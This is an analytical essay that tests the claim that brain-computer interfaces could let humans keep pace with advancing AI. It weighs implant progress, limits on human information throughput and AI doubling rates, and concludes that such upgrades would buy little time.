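2. What does X require, is there a way around it, and what else could people do with it?
3. What else will the same advances have made possible by the time X arrives?
4. Who would have to react for the conclusion to hold, and do they have a reason to?
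5. How large would the omitted effects have to be to reverse the conclusion, and does any evidence suggest that they are that large?

Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) record signals from the brain, often through implanted electrodes, and use software to turn them into words or commands. Some people hope they will also let humans keep up with AI. *The Merge*, Vance's profile of the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, describes the idea popular in Silicon Valley that human and artificial intelligence will eventually become one. *We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that humans will lose control of AI soon after AGI arrives unless they become superintelligent too, so more people worried about AI should work on BCIs.

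An implant that made people superintelligent might well help if it existed today. But the post estimated that such an upgrade was about 15 years away and that humans would lose control in about 6. On those estimates, roughly 11 years now remain until the upgrade and a little over two until the loss of control, so the research would have to go almost five times as fast as expected. A commenter who had left a neuroscience PhD to work on AI safety thought it would be easier to delay the loss of control than to speed up the upgrade.

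Current brain implants are still far from improving on healthy people's abilities. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) describes Casey Harrell, who has the paralyzing disease ALS and used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over almost 23 months. He rated 79 percent of over 180,000 sentences as correct or mostly correct. That is a very good result for someone who can't speak clearly, but most people can already do better by speaking. Human Progress quotes a Reuters report from January 2026 that Neuralink had 21 people in its trials worldwide. Its competitor Synchron still has to complete a large trial before it can ask American regulators for approval, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026). More money could pay for more trials, but it can't shorten the time needed to see how an implant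 performs over years of use.

A better BCI requires AI, among other things. Jin (2026), in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*, reports that Neuralink trained an AI on 50,000 hours of brain signals, after which users could move a cursor faster than healthy people do. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says the company is backing a new BCI laboratory and that AI will speed up the laboratory's work in neuroscience, bioengineering and device design. If AI does most of the work of inventing an upgrade, the upgrade will arrive after AI that is very good at science, which is the AI it was supposed to help people keep up with.

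The limit may be the brain rather than the connection. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) discusses a survey by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, who found that people in a wide range of tasks act on only about 10 bits of information per second. Typing through an implant with a huge number of electrodes might therefore be about as fast as talking on the phone. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that other scientists dispute the figure for the unconscious control of movement, but they seem to accept it for deliberate thought, which people would need to supervise an AI.

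Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that one user typed 110 characters a minute. At about one bit per character, a common estimate for English, that is slightly less than 2 bits per second. Implants like this could therefore become about five times as fast before they reached the limit. Suppose, very generously, that a fivefold gain in typing speed made a person five times as good at every kind of mental work. If AI's abilities double at a steady rate, then:

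Time gained = AI's doubling time × log₂(improvement in the person)

Jaffe and Sherburn found that AI's efficiency at choosing experiments has been doubling about every three months. At that rate, making people five times better at this would let them keep up for seven more months, and making them a hundred times better would give them about twenty. This agrees fairly well with Shulman's estimate in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023) that such enhancements would let people keep up for no more than a few weeks or months. Shulman thought the bottleneck was the speed of human thought, and pointed out that an AI trying to help would understand people perfectly well through ordinary speech.

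凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026) describes a recent demonstration in which a Neuralink participant with ALS imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and the AI agent Grok carries it out on his computer. Doing the same task by moving a cursor with his thoughts would have taken dozens of small steps. He can now do far more with the same electrodes, but Grok does the extra work, and anyone who can talk could give the same instruction aloud. AI has become more useful to him, but he is no better at checking what it does.

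BCIs might still help with AI in other ways. Shulman suggests they could let American and Chinese leaders verify each other's honesty about a treaty on AI. That would be a valuable side benefit, and it might require much less advanced technology than a superintelligent brain would. But both leaders would have to agree to the test, and a reliable lie detector would also help a dictator find disloyal officials. Shulman also sees little sense in letting an AI that people don't trust read from and write to their brains.

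The original argument would hold only if AI slowed down by years, or if BCIs improved about as fast as AI for as long as people hoped to keep up. A long pause in AI development could cause that much delay, so a funder who expects one might reasonably support some research on enhancement. Nothing so far suggests that BCIs will improve that fast. But the isolated estimate is good enough for someone who wants to help paralyzed people talk to their families, because the benefit to Harrell doesn't depend on whether anyone keeps up with AI.
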